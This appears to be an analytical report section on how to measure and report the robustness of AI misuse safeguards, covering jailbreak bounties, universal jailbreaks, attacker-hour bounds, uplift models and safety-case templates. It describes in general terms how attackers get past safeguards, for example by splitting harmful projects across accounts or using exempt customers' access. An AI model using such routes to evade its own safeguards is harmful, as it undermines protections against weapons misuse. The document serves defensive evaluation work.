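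The choice of prompts also affects the comparison between the two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by attacker models that were instructed to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI warns that lower scores for the earlier models are therefore expected. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all possible attacks, and their failures are statistically independent. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the older model, the older model will refuse none and the newer one will refuse 90%, even though they are equally robust.

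To avoid overstating Astra's robustness, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. The test left out the classifiers that protect the model in normal use, so the deployed system should refuse more than the model does alone.

The same system card includes a second test with a more useful unit. Automated attackers converse with the model and adjust their approach after each answer. OpenAI plots the model's success rate against the attacker's budget. With a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Nguyen and colleagues recommended reporting results this way so that readers can choose the budget that matches the attacker they are worried about.

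### The case for counting hours and universal jailbreaks

A percentage counts every harmful response as an equal failure, but developers have good reason to give some jailbreaks more weight than others. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assumes that making a biological weapon takes months and that non-experts would need help with dozens of queries over weeks or longer. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks that don't make the model's answers worse.

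OpenAI makes a similar argument about biological and chemical weapons. It is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer of defence, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps.

If these assumptions are right, a universal jailbreak is the correct failure event for a claim about biological weapons. A safeguard that leaks a hundred isolated facts could be safer than one that leaks nothing until somebody finds a single method that gets it to reveal everything, even though counting harmful responses would rank the first safeguard as less safe.

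Hours are also a reasonable measure of effort, because attackers have to spend time to find a jailbreak. A safeguard that takes a month to beat will stop anyone who gives up after a weekend. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, including Astra, and it aims to make finding them take "considerable time and effort".

The argument is weaker when an attacker needs only a little help. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without the model. It still expects its safeguards to reduce the risk in that case, but is less confident that they will. In hacking, one exploit for an unknown flaw can be enough. This is partly why the dispute over Fable 5 was so hard to settle by asking whether the jailbreak was universal.

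For cyber misuse, OpenAI assesses risk across whole operations and campaigns. A user can split a harmful project into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI gives priority to attacks that work broadly, but also tracks narrow failures that enable an important step towards severe harm. To get a bound for this kind of claim, a developer would have to count each complete operation as one trial, even if it used several accounts.

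Claims that jailbreaks work on only a few questions or make the model's answers worse need results for each technique. Anthropic reports that most of the jailbreaks it has learned of seem to reduce the model's capabilities, sometimes substantially, but that it has done only limited testing. To support such claims, a developer could list how many target questions the model answered under each technique and how those answers scored against an unprotected model's.

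### A thousand malicious users

Suppose that 1,000 people want a model's help to make a weapon, and that the model has the filters tested in Anthropic's 2024 bounty. In that bounty, 183 active attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and found no universal jailbreaks. A developer can use either the number of attackers or the number of hours to calculate an upper bound on how many of the 1,000 will find one on average.

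| How the developer counts | Upper bound on the average number of successes |
|---|---|
| Attackers, if the users resemble the bounty's | 16 |
| Hours, if each user spends 10 | 6 |
| Hours, if each user spends 26 | 16 |
| Hours, if each user spends 100 | about 60 |
| Either, once someone has published a working method | 1,000 |

The two methods agree at 26 hours because that was the average effort in the bounty. Only the hour count gives an estimate for other levels of effort, and it does so by assuming that an attacker's chance of success per hour never changes. The total of 4,720 hours is also uncertain, and across its 90% interval the figure for 100-hour users ranges from 40 to 90.

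All the figures except the last assume that each user has to find a method alone. But once one person posts a universal jailbreak online, the other 999 can copy it without the skill or effort it took to find. The person who posts it doesn't have to be malicious, since many people probe AI models out of curiosity or for money, as the nearly 14,000 users of Anthropic's public demo showed.

Whether anybody finds a method matters much more than how many people do. In the demo, 1 of the 339 counted participants found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 1,000 users had the same chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 95%. The bounty's result is compatible with a chance even closer to 100%. A developer would need about 58,000 attackers without a success to show with 95% confidence that a group of 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

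Finders might also keep their methods secret. But if the true success rate equaled the bounty's upper bound and 1 finder in 20 published, there would still be a 56% chance that somebody published a method that all 1,000 could use.

A bound per prompt does little to support a claim about universal jailbreaks, because it doesn't concern methods. A bound per attacker helps only after the developer multiplies it by the number of attackers, and the result is usually too weak to be reassuring. Long campaigns by skilled attackers are better evidence, because they show whether sustained effort can produce a reusable method. For a deployed model, the most direct unit is calendar time. The developer can count the months when anyone could look for a universal jailbreak but none became public.

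Anthropic had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for at most 1 day in every 5 to 10. It later reported, in February 2026, that it knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months. If public jailbreaks appear at a constant rate, six months without one gives an upper bound of about six a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have to fix each one within about six days to keep the total below 1 day in 10, or within about twelve days to keep it below 1 day in 5.

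The record of no public jailbreaks therefore supports Anthropic's prediction only if repairs are fast. Anthropic reports that the jailbreaks it learned of privately, through its bounty and outside testers, took longer to fix than it had hoped. Companies it pays to search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks have found no universal ones, but it notes that they may not have reached the places where people trade them. This information dates from February, and Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026.

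Rewards for reporting jailbreaks affect whether a method spreads. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a novice attacker has less than $30,000, so the top reward is more than a finder could earn by selling to one such attacker. But a finder can sell the same method many times, and one who wants attention may give it away.

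### From red-team effort to risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They aimed to turn red-team results into an estimate of risk.

The developer asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team then tries to get the model to fulfil them, and graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). Each person gets a separate curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time. A method that works on everything makes the curve rise quickly, while a series of narrow jailbreaks makes it rise slowly, so the developer doesn't have to decide how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as "universal".

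Account bans would interrupt this test, so the developer measures them separately. The developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned but lets them keep their accounts, then adds a time penalty to their curves. The size of the penalty depends on how long a second red team takes to get a new account past identity checks.

The developer then uses the curves in what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much the AI system adds to existing risk. Let p_pre(t) be an attacker's chance of success after working for time t with an unprotected model, and p_post(t) the chance with safeguards. If an attacker makes Q requests per day and needs E(r) extra days to get r requests past the safeguards, then

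p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. The yearly risk is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model.

An invented example shows how the extra time reduces risk. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year. With an unprotected model, an attacker who works for 20 days has a 10% chance of success, and one who stops sooner has none. If 60% of attackers would persist for 20 days, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 1.2 a year. Now suppose safeguards add 30 days and only 15% of attackers would persist for 50. The expected number falls to 0.3. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, attackers no longer need the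 extra 30 days, and the number returns to 1.2.

Hours suit this model because it compares the time that safeguards add to an attack with the time that attackers are willing to spend. It still needs enough attackers. If ten red-teamers work for 100 hours each and none fulfils a request, all ten curves are flat, and the test shows only that most people like them would need more than 100 hours to succeed. Up to 26% might succeed sooner. The developer has to guess the rest of the curve or keep testing.

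### Responding before the harm happens

Clymer and colleagues assume that a universal jailbreak might appear at any moment after release, so their argument doesn't rely on the absence of one. They ask how long the developer would then have to react. In their simulation, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level after the safeguards had failed completely, because each misuse attempt takes a long time. A developer who can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be fast enough.

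The three-month figure depends on example settings, and Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month response time arbitrarily. They call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume in the simulation that a public jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse. That seems optimistic if news of the jailbreak attracts attackers who had thought the model was too well protected. They warn that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm, or when the harm comes within days.

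The approach does replace a claim that is very hard to test, that nobody in the world will find a jailbreak, with an easier one, that the developer will respond in time. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response in drills. Suppose a developer secretly introduces 20 different jailbreaks on separate occasions, and its staff detect and fix each one within a month. If the drills resemble real attacks, the upper bound on the chance of a late response is 13.9%. The unit is one jailbreak from first use to repair, so monitoring a million conversations during the same 20 drills would not lower the bound.

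Detection is the difficult part, because the month starts only when the developer notices the problem. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working after release, search the internet for new methods and buy them on black markets. Anthropic's bounty hunters, of whom an average of more than 100 are active each month, serve a similar purpose. But Anthropic has given less priority to offline monitoring, in which classifiers examine conversations afterwards, because it didn't find the results actionable enough. Its ability to respond in time therefore depends more on people reporting the jailbreaks they find and on its own searches for public methods.

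### When a developer calls the risk low

Developers usually state their overall conclusion in words. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI believes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Anthropic puts its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the aim of showing that misuse risk is "tolerably low".

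No jailbreak test alone can support a claim about the risk of catastrophe, whatever the unit of trial, because developers can't run trials of a catastrophe. They need to know how many people will try to cause one, how much the model would help them, and how far the safeguards would delay them. A zero-failure bound helps estimate only the delay.

It also covers only people who are subject to the safeguards. Anthropic exempts some customers from its classifiers, including up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company. An attacker could steal an exempt customer's access or pose as a legitimate researcher. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it vets these customers, but a test in which 10,000 attackers all failed would provide no evidence about this risk.

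A developer can also argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous. In its paper, Google DeepMind calls this an inability safety case, in contrast to one that relies on safeguards. If the argument holds, the jailbreak bound hardly matters, since an attacker who got past every filter would gain little.

### What to report

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out a five-step plan, which Clymer and colleagues follow in their example. The developer describes the attackers and the harm that the safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, tests them, plans how to keep testing and responding after release, and argues that the evidence is sufficient. This order helps with the choice of unit because the developer has to name the event and the population before anyone has seen a result.

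In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a post about the Clymer paper, the AI Security Institute adds that developers need to choose a measure of how well safeguards work and set a threshold for each level of risk. A threshold of "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" would be a poor choice, because a developer could meet it with 1,000 people working for one hour each.

Kaur's template in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* is more statistical. It has 22 fields, which the developer fills in for each model and harm category before using a clean result in a safety case. Here are the main ones, completed as far as possible for Anthropic's 2024 bounty:

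| Field | Entry for the bounty |
|---|---|
| Harm category and threat model | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; non-experts |
| Attack procedure | Adaptive attacks by recruited testers |
| Unit of trial and exact n | 183 active attackers |
| Failures in the same unit | 0, or 1 if the deployment error counts |
| Correlation between trials | Unknown |
| Exact upper bound | 1.6% |
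| Upper bound adjusted for correlation | 7.8% if groups of five always succeeded or failed together |
| How often the procedure breaks an unsafe system | Unknown; 1.2% of attackers passed every level of the later demo |
| How often it breaks an acceptably safe system | Unknown |
| Success of unfamiliar types of attack | Not separated from the rest |

The template also covers how closely the test resembles each part of real use and whether rewording a request changes the result. Kaur designed many of the fields for lists of prompts, so a developer reporting a bounty should add the hours each attacker spent, the rewards and any excluded cases.

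One field covers how much evidence the developer needs before release, which Kaur derives from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer should release only when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to L. If the odds start even and L = 100, the test has to multiply the odds of safety by 100.

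Suppose 1.2% of attackers would break an unsafe system and 0.1% would break an acceptably safe one. The bounty's 183 attackers, who all failed, would then multiply the odds that the system is acceptably safe by (0.999/0.988)^183, or about 7.6. Multiplying the odds by 100 would take 416 failed attackers. Both success rates are guesses, but writing them down would show readers what the developer assumed.

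The last step is to state the strongest claim that the test supports. For a harm that occurs on 1% of prompts in an unsafe model and half as often in a safe one, Kaur calculates that 458 clean prompts raise the odds that the model is safe tenfold. If the unsafe rate is 0.01%, the same increase requires 46,049 clean prompts. A developer with 520 clean prompts could therefore claim the tenfold increase when the unsafe rate is 1%, but only the upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate when it is 0.01%.

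Developers already have most of the information the template requires. But in the nine documents that Kaur reviewed, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, only one result came with even the exact counts. The newest document dates from May 2025, so the review doesn't show how much developers disclose now. OpenAI's card for Astra includes two of the details that a bare percentage omits, namely 95% intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests and how robustness changes with the attacker's budget.
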